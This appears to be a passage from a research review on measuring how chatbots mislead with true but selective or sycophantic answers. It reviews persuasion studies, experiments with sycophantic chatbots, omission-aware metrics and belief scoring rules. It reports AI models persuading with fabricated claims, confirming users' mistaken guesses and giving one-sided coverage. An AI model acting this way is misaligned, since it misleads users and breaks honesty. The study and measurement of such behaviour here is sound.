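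Larger experiments on political opinions also suggest that falsehoods add little persuasive force. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the UK talk to one of 19 language models, which was instructed to argue for a set position on one of 707 political issues. The researchers tried eight persuasion strategies. Concentrating on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some strategies from the psychology of persuasion, such as reframing an issue in moral terms, did worse than the bare instruction. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

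A model with web search rated 81% of these claims as accurate, and its scores on a subset correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. But the most persuasive set-ups tended to be less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

This could mean that false claims persuade better than true ones, or that a model makes more errors when it packs in as many facts as possible. Hackenburg and colleagues found some support for the second explanation. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more false claims were no more persuasive. The researchers also told a Llama model to use fabricated information, and it did not become more persuasive. But this test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

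This seems to conflict with the conspiracy experiments, in which the model became less persuasive when it had to be accurate. The supply of true facts may again explain the difference. Inventing facts adds little to an argument about tax or housing policy, because true ones are available for either side, but it helps much more in arguing that the Moon landings were faked.

The political experiments give a reason to test whole conversations, because talking to GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word persuasive message the same model had written. They can't show that anyone's beliefs became less accurate, since opinions about policy are not true or false in the way that a claim about a drug is.

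### Chatbots with no instructions to persuade

In all of these experiments, the researchers told the model to persuade. An ordinary chatbot has no such instructions, and the user often introduces the mistaken idea. Batista and Griffiths (2026) examined this situation in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, first with a mathematical argument and then with a number puzzle.

Suppose a user is trying to work out how something behaves and tells a chatbot their current hypothesis. An impartial chatbot replies with examples sampled from the world as it is, while a sycophantic one replies with examples sampled as if the user's hypothesis were true. A user who mistakes the sycophantic chatbot's examples for impartial ones will take each as new support for the hypothesis.

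More exactly, the user gives each hypothesis $h$ a probability $p(h)$ and states one of them, $h^*$, chosen at random in proportion to those probabilities. The chatbot then draws an example $d$ from $p(d \mid h^*)$, and the user updates by Bayes' rule. The user's average belief after the update is

$$\sum_{d} \frac{p(d \mid h)\,p(h)}{\sum_{h'} p(d \mid h')\,p(h')} \; \sum_{h^*} p(d \mid h^*)\,p(h^*) \;=\; \sum_{d} p(d \mid h)\,p(h) \;=\; p(h)$$

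because the sum over $h^*$ is the same as the sum in the denominator and cancels it. On average, then, users end each round with the belief they started with.

Individual users still change their minds. If 100 people all think that hypothesis A is 70% likely and hypothesis B 30% likely, then after enough rounds about 70 will be almost certain of A and about 30 almost certain of B. Those numbers would be the same whichever hypothesis was true, because the truth does not appear in the formula.

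The puzzle is a version of a task the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. The 557 participants learned that the sequence 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule. In each of three rounds, they saw a sequence, guessed the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. The first sequence was always 2-4-6, and a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 supplied the other two. The rule was that all three numbers were even. A natural first guess, that the numbers go up by two, is too narrow.

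The researchers varied how the chatbot chose its sequences.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To fit the rule but break the participant's guess (2-8-14) | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit both the rule and the guess (8-10-12) | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| By default, with no instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

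The chatbot in the third row had instructions to show only genuine examples of the rule. A fact-checker would have rated statements such as "8-10-12 follows the rule" true. Seeing two such examples made participants more confident, although over 90% of them had the wrong rule.

Participants who saw random examples found the rule about five times as often as those who used the default chatbot. Most still failed, but their loss of confidence was also an improvement, because someone who goes from 80% to 25% confidence in a wrong answer has a more accurate belief.

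A fifth version of the chatbot had instructions to validate participants' thinking enthusiastically, and 11.8% of its users found the rule. Users of the default chatbot did no better, so the default chatbot's examples probably contributed more to their poor results than praise did.

Batista and Griffiths predicted that people would find the rule less often when they saw examples that fitted their guess than when they saw examples that broke it. The results were in that direction, with 8.4% and 14.1% finding the rule, but the difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.143$). The effect on confidence was clear, with a gap of about 30 points between the two groups.

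The paper also reports that the default chatbot was statistically equivalent to the one that confirmed people's guesses. This is weak evidence that people were equally likely to find the rule with either chatbot, because the test allowed a difference of up to 11.9 percentage points, which is more than the success rate in either group. The evidence is stronger for confidence, where the two groups' averages were only 4 points apart.

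More people dropped out of the group with random examples, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. People who gave up in frustration may have been the ones doing badly. But even if confidence had stayed the same for everyone missing from the random group, the group's average confidence would still have fallen by about 48 points. If the same share had left without naming a rule, counting them all as wrong would still give a success rate of about 25%.

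The task is the bigger limitation, because nobody has a stake in a rule about even numbers and the typical participant finished in under six minutes. Batista and Griffiths note that beliefs about politics or society might be harder to shift, or easier if developers have trained their models especially hard to avoid giving offence on those subjects.

### Why people don't allow for missing evidence

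The participants in the number puzzle did not know how the chatbot chose its examples. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, used a simple computer program in place of a chatbot and found that many people don't correct for selection even when they know about it, unlike the informed user in the simulations, who tries to.

Participants had to estimate the average of six numbers drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one of the numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The program then showed them more of the numbers, favouring those on the side of their guess. If someone had guessed "above", it showed all the remaining numbers over 100, and added lower ones only if there were fewer than three of these. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before they could begin. They earned money for accurate estimates.

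Suppose the first number is 130 and the participant guesses "above". The program shows 110, 130 and 150, and holds back two numbers. The four visible numbers average 130. But the hidden ones must be below 100, so each is worth 70 on average, and the best estimate is

$$\frac{130 + 110 + 130 + 150 + 70 + 70}{6} = 110$$

A comparison group received the same information with nothing hidden, because the program showed a 70 or a 130 in place of each missing number. The two groups' estimates differed considerably, with those of people who had to infer the missing numbers leaning towards their first guess.

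Participants did not all make the mistake to the same degree. Among those whose answers followed a stable pattern, 87% either corrected fully for the hidden numbers or ignored them completely. In the example, someone who corrects fully answers 110, and someone who ignores the hidden numbers answers 130. An average effect on belief can therefore hide the difference between people who are misled and people who are not misled at all.

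Enke then tested whether the second group found the correction too difficult or never thought of it. The evidence favours the latter. A short on-screen reminder to consider the numbers they did not see reduced the error by about half. Making the visible numbers harder to average increased the error, even though the hidden numbers were just as easy to work out. Many people also ignored hidden numbers that the program had left out at random. In that case there was no selection to correct for, and they knew the average value of a hidden number.

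*Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) reports strong evidence of the same error in an investment game. Participants learned from the outcomes of other people's investments, and the evidence suggests they neglected how those outcomes had been selected.

Chatbot users face a harder problem than Enke's participants did, because they don't know how the information they see was selected, and a conversation about medical trials takes more effort to follow than a few numbers. Reminding users that an answer may leave out relevant studies might help some of them. But the reminder in the experiment worked for people who could calculate exactly what was missing, which chatbot users can't do.

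### True headlines about vaccines

The damage that true statements do also depends on how many people see them. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) estimated the impact of Facebook posts about COVID-19 vaccines by combining each post's exposure (how many people saw it) with its persuasive effect on those who saw it. They compared posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false with unflagged posts that were sceptical of the vaccines.

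One of the unflagged items was a Chicago Tribune article whose headline began "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine" and said that health officials were investigating why. CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* reports that more than 50 million people saw it on Facebook, over six times the views of all flagged posts combined. The headline is accurate, but it shows that pragmatic distortion can occur in a single sentence, without a chatbot or conversation, because many readers will take it to mean that the vaccine killed the doctor.

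MIT Sloan (2024) reports that the misleading but unflagged content was less persuasive per view than the flagged posts, but did more to increase vaccine scepticism because far more people saw it. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* reports a 46-fold difference in influence between the two. In an exploratory analysis, Allen, Watts and Rand estimated that as many as 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen the vaccine-sceptical content.

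According to VaccineNation's summary of the research, the best predictor of a story's harmful effect was how strongly it implied that vaccines were a health risk. Fact-checkers rate what a story states, so their verdicts can miss that implication.

This research measured people's intention to get vaccinated, which is related to the accuracy of their beliefs but not the same. Its method of calculating impact would still suit chatbots, but it requires two quantities. The conspiracy experiments provide one, an effect of about 5 points when a model instructed to be accurate argues for a conspiracy theory. None of these experiments measured the other, the number of real conversations in which a chatbot selects facts to fit a false conclusion.

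## Extending claim scores to omissions, importance and implied meaning

Counting such conversations would be much easier if a program could recognise them from the transcript alone, because developers hold enormous numbers of transcripts, whereas finding out what users believe means questioning them. Evaluators must therefore first decide how far to extend claim-level scoring before measuring anyone's beliefs. Researchers have extended it to cover missing facts, the importance of each fact, the earlier turns of a dialogue, and what a text implies.

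The anxiety supplement example is a simple test of each extension. Under the original formula, the one-sided reply scored 10/10 because all ten of its sentences about the six small trials were true. The fuller reply covered all nine trials but scored 9/10 because it got one publication year wrong. A useful extension should at least score the fuller reply higher.

### Counting missing facts

FActScore measures precision but not recall. To measure recall, someone has to list the facts an adequate answer must contain and count how many of them the model's answer states.

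Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *KnowMT-Bench*, did this for 801 questions in medicine, finance and law. Each question has a reference answer based on an authoritative source. A language model split these answers into must-have facts, and people checked and corrected the results. The final lists contain 4,467 facts, between five and six per question. To grade a chatbot, a second model compares each must-have fact with the chatbot's answer and decides whether the answer states it, contradicts it or does neither. If $F$ is the list and $F^+$ the facts that the answer states, then

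$$\text{recall} = \frac{|F^+|}{|F|}$$

The benchmark combines recall and precision into F1, their harmonic mean, which is high only if both are high. Its precision is stricter than FActScore's because a statement counts as correct only if the reference answer supports it, so a true detail that the reference answer leaves out lowers the score.

To apply the supplement, suppose the list has nine facts, one for each trial's result. The one-sided reply states six of them, so its recall is 67%, while the fuller reply's recall is 100%. Combining recall with the FActScore precision figures gives an F1 of 80% for the one-sided reply and 95% for the fuller one, which correctly ranks the fuller reply higher.

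The score depends on how the list is written. If the list had just two facts, that the small trials found a benefit and that the large ones did not, the one-sided reply would score 50%. Equal weighting is also a problem. A third chatbot that reported all three large trials and only three of the small ones would also score six out of nine, although its user would come away with a fairly accurate view.

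Writing lists by hand is practical for a fixed set of questions, but not for whatever users ask. Language models can instead draft lists from a set of documents. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, used such a tool and found that ordinary GPT-4o answers to open-ended queries covered only 24% of the listed facts. The lists reflected the documents the tool received, so a good answer that drew on other material could still cover few of the listed facts.

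The opposite error is more dangerous here. If the document search returns only the six small trials, the list will have six facts, and the one-sided reply will score 6/6.

### Weighting facts by importance

Wanner and colleagues mainly tested whether existing scores change when an answer loses its most important fact. They had GPT-4o answer 6,733 queries and make two altered copies of each answer, one with the key information removed and one with it falsified. When asked which tribe Geronimo belonged to, GPT-4o named the Apache. One copy left out that sentence but kept the account of his resistance to military campaigns, and the other had Sioux in place of Apache.

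The table compares average scores, in per cent, from FActScore and a new set of metrics called VITAL. In VITAL, a language model labels each claim as vital, okay or less important for answering the query, and the score uses only the vital claims. Recall likewise uses only the vital facts on the list.

| Score | Type of query | Original answer | Key fact missing | Key fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
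| FActScore | Open-ended | 83.6 | 83.6 | 78.8 |
| FActScore | Single answer | 82.6 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
| Precision, vital claims only | Single answer | 72.8 | 72.2 | 48.7 |
| Recall, vital facts only | Open-ended | 40.9 | 29.9 | 37.9 |
| Recall, vital facts only | Single answer | 52.4 | 27.5 | 36.7 |

Removing the key fact barely changed FActScore or precision on vital claims, because a missing fact leaves no claim to label. Weighting precision by importance helps catch false statements, but only recall can catch omissions.

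Even the falls in recall are hard to interpret, because removing the key information also shortened the answers. Answers to open-ended queries went from 29 claims to 20 on average, a drop of 31%, while recall of vital facts fell by 27%, which the shorter length alone could explain. Length is a less likely explanation for queries with a single answer, where recall of vital facts fell by 48% and the number of claims by only 24%.

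VITAL can also flag any response that lacks at least one vital fact. For open-ended queries, this test flagged 91% of the answers with the key fact removed, but also 87% of the original answers. The lists for these queries had almost ten vital facts each, and few answers included them all. Wanner and colleagues point out that it is unclear what matters most in a biography, for example.

The supplement example at least has an obvious choice of weights, the number of participants in each trial. The one-sided reply then covers 240 of 1,440 participants and gets a weighted recall of 17%. The reply that left out three small trials gets 92%. These scores match how well each reply would serve its user.

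But setting the weights requires a judgement about the evidence. If the large trials had used too low a dose, the small ones would deserve more weight than their size suggests. Wanner and colleagues leave open where weights should come from, and say that choosing them would require alignment with user preferences. That could reintroduce the problem, since a user who hopes the supplement works may well consider the favourable trials the most important.

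### Checking claims against earlier turns

Most factuality scores also ignore the earlier turns of a conversation. *VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) checks a dialogue turn by turn. A language model extracts the chatbot's claims from each turn, using the dialogue so far to work out what words like "he" and "it" refer to. VISTA then compares each claim with the document the chatbot retrieved for that turn and with a store of claims from earlier turns. It labels each claim that fails this check as contradicted, lacking evidence, an opinion, or an admission of not knowing. It adds verified claims and opinions to the store for the next turn.

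VISTA identified turns with unverifiable content more accurately than FActScore did on all four data sets and with all eight language models that Lewis and colleagues tried as checkers. On the largest data set, with DeepSeek-V3 as the checker, VISTA's accuracy was 82% and FActScore's was 64%. The smallest gain, on another data set, was under one percentage point.

The store of earlier claims made surprisingly little difference. Accuracy on the largest data set was 81.70% with it and 81.74% without it. Removing the dialogue from the extraction step lowered accuracy more, to 77%.

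Contradictions between turns were much harder to detect. Lewis and colleagues tested 500 dialogues, half of which contained one. With GPT-5 as the checker, the standard version of VISTA caught 15% of the contradictions, while a version that read the whole dialogue at every step caught 86%. In one dialogue, a speaker says their brother lives out of town and later says he lives in the city. Read separately, these claims could be about two brothers. The dialogue makes clear that there is only one, so splitting it into claims removed information the checker needed.

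The one-sided reply about the supplement and the three similar replies after it together still score 40/40 under VISTA, because every claim matches a trial that the chatbot retrieved and none contradicts another. VISTA checks whether a chatbot is faithful to its documents and consistent with itself, and a chatbot can pass both checks while always selecting trials that favor the same conclusion.

KnowMT-Bench instead tests whether the dialogue history makes the final answer worse. The model answers each question once in isolation and once after answering one to four related questions. Most models were less accurate after the related questions. For the small model Qwen-2.5-7B, F1 fell from 19.9% to 17.7%, and its answers used almost 50% more text per correct fact.

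Chen and colleagues traced the loss of accuracy mainly to the models' own earlier mistakes. When they replaced the earlier answers to 100 finance questions with correct ones, Qwen did better than it had with no history. They also tested GPT-4o with different kinds of flaws planted in the previous turn, and false statements about the topic of the final question did the most harm. Letting Qwen look things up at every turn raised its F1 to 41.0%, compared with 40.8% when it could look things up for single questions.

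These results are a good reason to test factuality in conversation, since a model may answer a question correctly when asked it in isolation but get it wrong after a few turns. But KnowMT-Bench grades only the final answer. If a chatbot described the large trials in its first reply and only the small ones in its last, its recall on the nine-fact list would be 67%, even though it had told the user all nine facts. The questions are also fixed in advance, so a scripted user can't become more convinced and ask more slanted questions. The benchmark therefore can't reproduce the feedback that misled the simulated users of the factual sycophant.

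### Grading what a text implies

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) treats missing context as a problem for fact-checking only if adding it would change the verdict from true to false or the reverse. The claim "Six trials found a benefit" passes this test because it remains true after someone adds that three larger trials found none. To catch this kind of omission, an evaluator has to write down the conclusion readers will draw and grade that too.

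Some researchers have tried to account for omissions by detecting half-truths, which are accurate claims that mislead because they omit something. In *Beware of deception*, Singamsetty, Madaan and colleagues (2023) trained a model to label political statements as true, half-true or false, and it reached an F1 of 82%. However, its input included extracts from the fact-checkers' explanations of their ratings, so a person had usually already found the missing fact.

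*The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung, 2025) describes TRACER, a system that has to work out for itself which facts matter. In the paper's example, a politician says that unemployment is at its lowest level in half a century and that this shows the government's policies are working. TRACER first sorts the available evidence into what the claim presents (the official figure) and what it leaves hidden. The hidden evidence is that most new jobs were part-time or gig work, that many discouraged workers no longer counted as unemployed, and that hiring was strong in hospitality and retail.

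Next, a language model writes out the implied conclusion, in this example that the economy is doing well. It lists the assumptions behind that conclusion and checks, for each one, whether the conclusion would still hold if that assumption were false. Hidden evidence matters if it bears on an assumption the conclusion depends on. The facts about part-time work and discouraged workers meet this condition, but the one about hospitality does not, so TRACER changes the verdict from true to half-true.

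Adding TRACER to an existing fact-checking method raised the share of half-truths it caught from 38% to 67%. But human fact-checkers gave a different rating to 45% of the claims that the combined system labelled half-true.

TRACER also starts with all the relevant evidence. *Debating the Unspoken* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the more realistic case in which a system has to search for it. In its system, RADAR, one language model argues for a claim, a second looks for missing or selective evidence, and a third gives the verdict. When RADAR used retrieved evidence instead of complete evidence, its F1 fell from 61% to 57% for half-truths and from 59% to 46% for true claims. The second model sometimes raised minor points that led RADAR to label a true claim a half-truth. These tests used GPT-4o mini. A stronger model would probably do better, but it would still need the search to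 find the missing fact.

Work on news and social media points to the same difficulty. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) reports that missing background is the main reason news previews mislead. *RCMN* (2026) reports that language models can often predict how readers will interpret a message, but are much less reliable at identifying how it misleads, particularly when it does so by omission. Writing down the implied conclusion therefore seems easier than identifying what makes the message misleading.

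In the supplement example, the implied conclusion is easy to find. The one-sided reply implies that the supplement works, which the evidence doesn't support. If an evaluator counts this conclusion as an eleventh claim, the reply's score falls from 10/10 to 10/11. The fuller reply correctly implies that the evidence is against the supplement, so its score rises from 9/10 to 10/11. The replies tie at 91%, so to separate them the evaluator has to grade the implied conclusion separately or give it a large weight.

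### Measuring one-sided coverage

Some developers look for slanted coverage without working out what it implies. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an evaluation with about 500 questions, five for each of 100 topics, ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grading model scores the answers from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias, with lower scores better. One kind, "asymmetric coverage", means emphasising one perspective or omitting others when several are legitimate and the user has not asked for only one. OpenAI notes that this can happen "even when individual facts are correct".

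Of the four models tested, o3 had the highest bias score, 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Asymmetric coverage was one of the three most common problems. OpenAI also applied the method to real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of responses showed signs of political bias. It is hard to estimate how common a problem is in any other way, and this is probably the best argument for grading transcripts. However, OpenAI's estimate excludes behaviour tied to web search, where a chatbot would choose among sources.

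Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests for help, each pair written from opposing political viewpoints. A model is even-handed if its two answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%. The later Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 95% and 96%, according to Anthropic's *Election safeguards update*.

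A model can get a high score of this kind while giving one-sided answers. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in only 46% of its responses and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. Some prompts asked for a persuasive essay, where arguing one side is reasonable. But a model can be perfectly even-handed by giving each side an equally slanted answer, and a user sees only one of those answers.

Balance is also different from accuracy. NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, objects to OpenAI's measure, arguing that nobody needs both sides of flat-earth theory. OpenAI's definition excludes illegitimate views, but the grader then has to decide which views are legitimate. An answer about the supplement with five sentences on the favourable trials and five on the unfavourable ones would be balanced, but it would still make the supplement look better than it should, because the unfavourable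 trials had 83% of the participants.

### Would a complete list of claims be enough?

A defender of claim scoring could reply that these repairs fall short only because researchers have tried them separately. An evaluator could list everything a conversation states, implies or should have included, weight each entry by importance, and grade them all. Any false belief a user takes away can be written as a sentence, so a complete list would contain it.

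This defence works well for some purposes. The combined list for the one-sided reply would show ten true claims, three omitted trials that included most of the participants, and one unsupported conclusion. For common questions with settled answers, such as whether a vaccine causes autism, experts could write such lists in advance and developers could test every new model against them. This would catch many problems that today's factuality scores miss.

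The word "complete" is a problem because a conversation contains a limited number of statements, but people might infer any number of things from them. Someone who reads the ten sentences may conclude that the supplement works, that it is safe, that scientists agree about it, or that there is no need to see a doctor. TRACER records only one implied conclusion per claim, and someone has to choose which. The conclusion also often comes from several sentences together, as it does here, where none of the ten suggests much by itself.

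*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, cites Chan and colleagues' observation that a logically sound claim can mislead because readers infer more than its premises support. The survey accepts this as a limit on the methods it covers. It adds that splitting a text may preserve the truth of every part without preserving what the whole implies.

What a text implies also depends on the reader. Tang and colleagues tested RADAR on the claim that the boxer Wladimir Klitschko sold his Olympic medal at auction to help Ukrainian children. He sold it in 2012, but RADAR rated the claim half-true because readers may connect the sale with the war that began in 2022. A reader who remembers the auction won't make that mistake, and nobody reading the same sentence in 2013 could have made it.

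A whole transcript can also affect different people differently. Suppose two people ask a chatbot what evidence there is that the supplement helps with anxiety, and both receive the ten sentences. The first knows nothing about the subject, and their confidence that it works rises from 60% to 80%. The second has already read the three large trials, is 10% confident, and wants to know the evidence on the other side. This person learns about the six small trials, stays at 10%, and now has an accurate picture of all nine.

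If the supplement does nothing, the conversation has left the first person 20 percentage points worse off than no conversation would have, and has informed the second. Yet every transcript score is the same for both people: 10/10 for precision, 67% for recall, 17% for weighted recall, and 10/11 when the implied conclusion is included.

Importance also varies between users. If the supplement interacts with blood thinners, a warning about that is the most important fact in the answer for users who take them and almost irrelevant for everyone else. Even two users with the same knowledge and needs may react differently if only one realises that the chatbot tends to report favourable evidence.

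The defender could respond by writing a separate list for each kind of user. The evaluator would then have to specify what the user believed beforehand, why they asked, how they think the chatbot selects its facts, and what they would infer from the answer. This amounts to simulating a listener, and the evaluator can't determine most of these details from the transcript.

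## Choosing which beliefs to measure and how to score them

To learn these details, an evaluator has to question the user, or a stand-in for the user. Asking whether the chatbot was misleading isn't enough. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 students debugged two machine-learning models, one with a chatbot that validated their misconceptions and one with a chatbot that tended to correct them. On average, students achieved 49% of the possible improvement in the model's performance with the corrective chatbot, but only 5% with the sycophantic one. Yet 71% noticed no difference between the chatbots.

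A better approach is to ask people what they believe about the subject before and after the conversation, and compare their answers with the truth. The result depends on which beliefs evaluators ask about and how they score the answers, and either choice can turn an apparent harm into an apparent benefit.

### Writing the questions

The evaluator should finalize the statements before the conversation, because anyone who has read the transcript can find a belief that probably improved or one that probably got worse. Knowing what people tend to get wrong helps the evaluator write good statements in advance. Bo and colleagues took their statements from the beliefs and misconceptions of students in a pilot study.

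The list should include the conclusion the user will act on. If an evaluator asks only about supporting facts, the one-sided reply about the anxiety supplement will score very well, because its readers learn many true facts about six small trials. The list should also include supporting facts, because they help show where a user went wrong. Someone who wrongly believes the supplement works may never have heard of the large trials, or may know about them and discount them.

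The list also needs both true and false statements. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, point out that a test with only false statements can't distinguish people who spot falsehoods from people who doubt everything. A chatbot that made its users distrust all medical research would do well on such a test. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis covering 194,438 people in 40 countries, found that people distinguish true from false news well but lean towards doubt, being slightly better at rejecting false items than at accepting true ones. A list with only true statements would instead reward a chatbot for making people credulous.

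Conversations can also change beliefs that nobody discussed. Someone who comes to believe in the supplement may also come to think that doctors ignore cheap remedies. In the first three experiments in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello and colleagues, 2026), participants also filled in a questionnaire about conspiracy beliefs in general before and after the chat. For *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues asked people in the UK to rate eight true and eight false statements on four political topics, and also asked about their trust in institutions and their political views. Researching a topic made people's factual beliefs more accurate. It also moved their political views in a progressive direction, whether they used a chatbot or a search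 engine.

Finally, people should answer with probabilities. Luettgau and colleagues used a seven-point scale from "disagree" to "agree", which shows the direction of a change but not how sure anyone is. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) describes a study with two sliders, one for how far participants believed a statement and one for how confident they were in that belief. The two answers are hard to combine, because someone who puts belief at 50 and confidence at 100 might be certain that the odds are even or might firmly hold that the statement is half right. A single question avoids this ambiguity: "What is the chance, from 0% to 100%, that this statement is true?" Some people will answer 50% to mean they have no idea, but this matters little because an actual estimate of 50% also expresses ignorance.

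### Three ways to score a set of beliefs

Suppose there are $n$ statements. Let $b_i$ be the probability that the user gives to statement $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The Brier score is the average squared error:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(b_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. A perfectly informed user scores 0, a user who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25, and a user who is certain and wrong every time scores 1. (Some researchers add up the errors for both possible answers, "true" and "false", which doubles these figures.)

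The logarithmic score uses the probability that the user gave to the correct answer, which is $b_i$ for a true statement and $1-b_i$ for a false one:

$$\text{Log} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln(\text{probability given to the correct answer})$$

Lower is again better, but this score penalises misplaced certainty much more heavily. If a user's confidence in a falsehood rises from 90% to 99%, the Brier score for that statement goes from 0.81 to 0.98, while the logarithmic score doubles from 2.3 to 4.6. At 100% it is infinite. One participant who drags a slider to the end can make a study's average infinite, so in practice evaluators have to limit answers to a range such as 1% to 99%.

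Guay and colleagues recommend a third measure, discernment, as the main outcome for studies of misinformation. It is the average belief in the true statements minus the average belief in the false ones:

$$D = \bar{b}_{\text{true}} - \bar{b}_{\text{false}}$$

A higher discernment score is better. Discernment is easy to explain and works with any rating scale, but unlike the other two measures, it is not a proper scoring rule.

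### Why a score should be proper

A scoring rule is strictly proper if people get the best expected score by reporting exactly what they believe, and a worse one by reporting anything else. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show that the Brier and logarithmic scores both have this property. For the Brier score the proof is short. If a user believes that a statement has probability $p$ of being true but reports $q$, the score they should expect is

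$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The user can't change the first term, and the second is smallest when $q = p$.

Measuring error in plain percentage points, $|b_i - y_i|$, fails this test. Someone who is 70% sure of a statement expects an error of 42 points if they say 70% but only 30 points if they say 100%. The teaching note *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) gives the general result that people do best under this measure by rounding their belief to 0 or 1. Discernment has the same weakness because, on a list with equal numbers of true and false statements, it equals 1 minus twice the average error, with the error written as a fraction.

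A score that people could raise by exaggerating their beliefs also rises when a chatbot makes them overconfident, so the problem matters even though most participants in chatbot studies have no reason to lie. Take a user who rates ten true and ten false statements, leans the right way on seven of each, and is 70% confident every time. This user is perfectly calibrated. If a flattering chatbot then provides no information but makes the user certain of everything they already leaned towards, discernment rises from 0.16 to 0.40, which looks like a large improvement, while the Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.30. We can expect sycophancy to cause this kind of change, so discernment is a risky main measure for chatbots.

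### One conversation, several verdicts

The supplement can show how far the scores disagree. Suppose a chatbot describes the six small trials, leaves out the three large ones, and truthfully warns that the supplement interacts with blood thinners. The evaluator asks about four statements. (The beliefs are invented, and the supplement in fact does nothing for anxiety.)

| Statement | Truth | Belief before | Belief after | Squared error before | Squared error after |
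|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most trials of the supplement found a benefit | 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| The supplement reduces anxiety | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| The supplement interacts with blood thinners | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| The largest trials found a benefit | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.64 |

Five ways of scoring these answers give three different verdicts.

| Score | Before | After | Verdict |
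|---|---|---|---|
| True statements believed (above 50%) | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | Better |
| Correct beliefs, counting all four statements | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | No change |
| Discernment | 0.10 | 0.10 | No change |
| Brier score | 0.205 | 0.295 | Worse |
| Logarithmic score | 0.602 | 0.785 | Worse |

The count of true statements believed improves because the chatbot did teach the user true things, but it excludes the false conclusions the user drew from them. Discernment stays the same because belief in every statement, true or false, rose by 30 points, and the equal rises cancel out.

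The Brier score worsens because the user started out neither too trusting nor too sceptical. Their average belief was 50%, and half the statements were true. For such a user, raising every belief by 30 points adds exactly $0.3^2 = 0.09$ to the score. The same rise could have improved the score of a user who started out doubting everything. This is a good reason to report average belief in true and false statements separately, whatever the main score. Guay and colleagues recommend doing so because two interventions can have identical effects on discernment even when one makes people more trusting and the other more sceptical.

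Bo and colleagues found a similar disagreement between measures in real data. Their students rated twelve statements, half of them true, from −100 (sure it is false) to 100 (sure it is true). Average confidence in the right direction was about 22 points lower with the sycophantic chatbot than with the corrective one ($p < 0.0001$), although the size of the effect varied with how much students normally used AI. The number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly ($p = 0.62$). The confidence measure is not a proper scoring rule either, since it rises in direct proportion to confidence, but unlike the count, it takes into account how confident students were.

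### Weighting beliefs by what depends on them

So far each statement counts equally, which is hard to defend when one of them will determine what the user does. The evaluator can instead give each statement a weight $w_i$, with the weights adding up to 1:

$$\text{weighted Brier} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(b_i - y_i)^2$$

This remains strictly proper as long as every weight is positive and the evaluator sets the weights without looking at the answers.

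The same conversation can harm one user and help another, even if both have the same beliefs as before, because different statements matter to them. One user is deciding whether to replace therapy with the supplement, so the statement that it reduces anxiety gets a weight of 0.7 and the other three get 0.1 each. This user's score worsens from 0.178 to 0.412, much more than the unweighted score did. The other user takes blood thinners. If the statement about the interaction gets the weight of 0.7 instead, the score improves from 0.232 to 0.142.

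A developer who picks the weights after seeing the results can make almost any chatbot look good. Guay and colleagues argue that even equal weighting involves a value judgement, and that researchers should state theirs in a preregistration, a public plan filed before the study begins. But preregistration doesn't settle who should make that judgement. Doctors know better than users which facts bear on a medical decision, but they don't know what a particular user is deciding. A sensible division is for users to state their decision beforehand and for independent experts to weight the statements for it. The evaluator should also publish the unweighted score so that readers can see how much the weights change the result.

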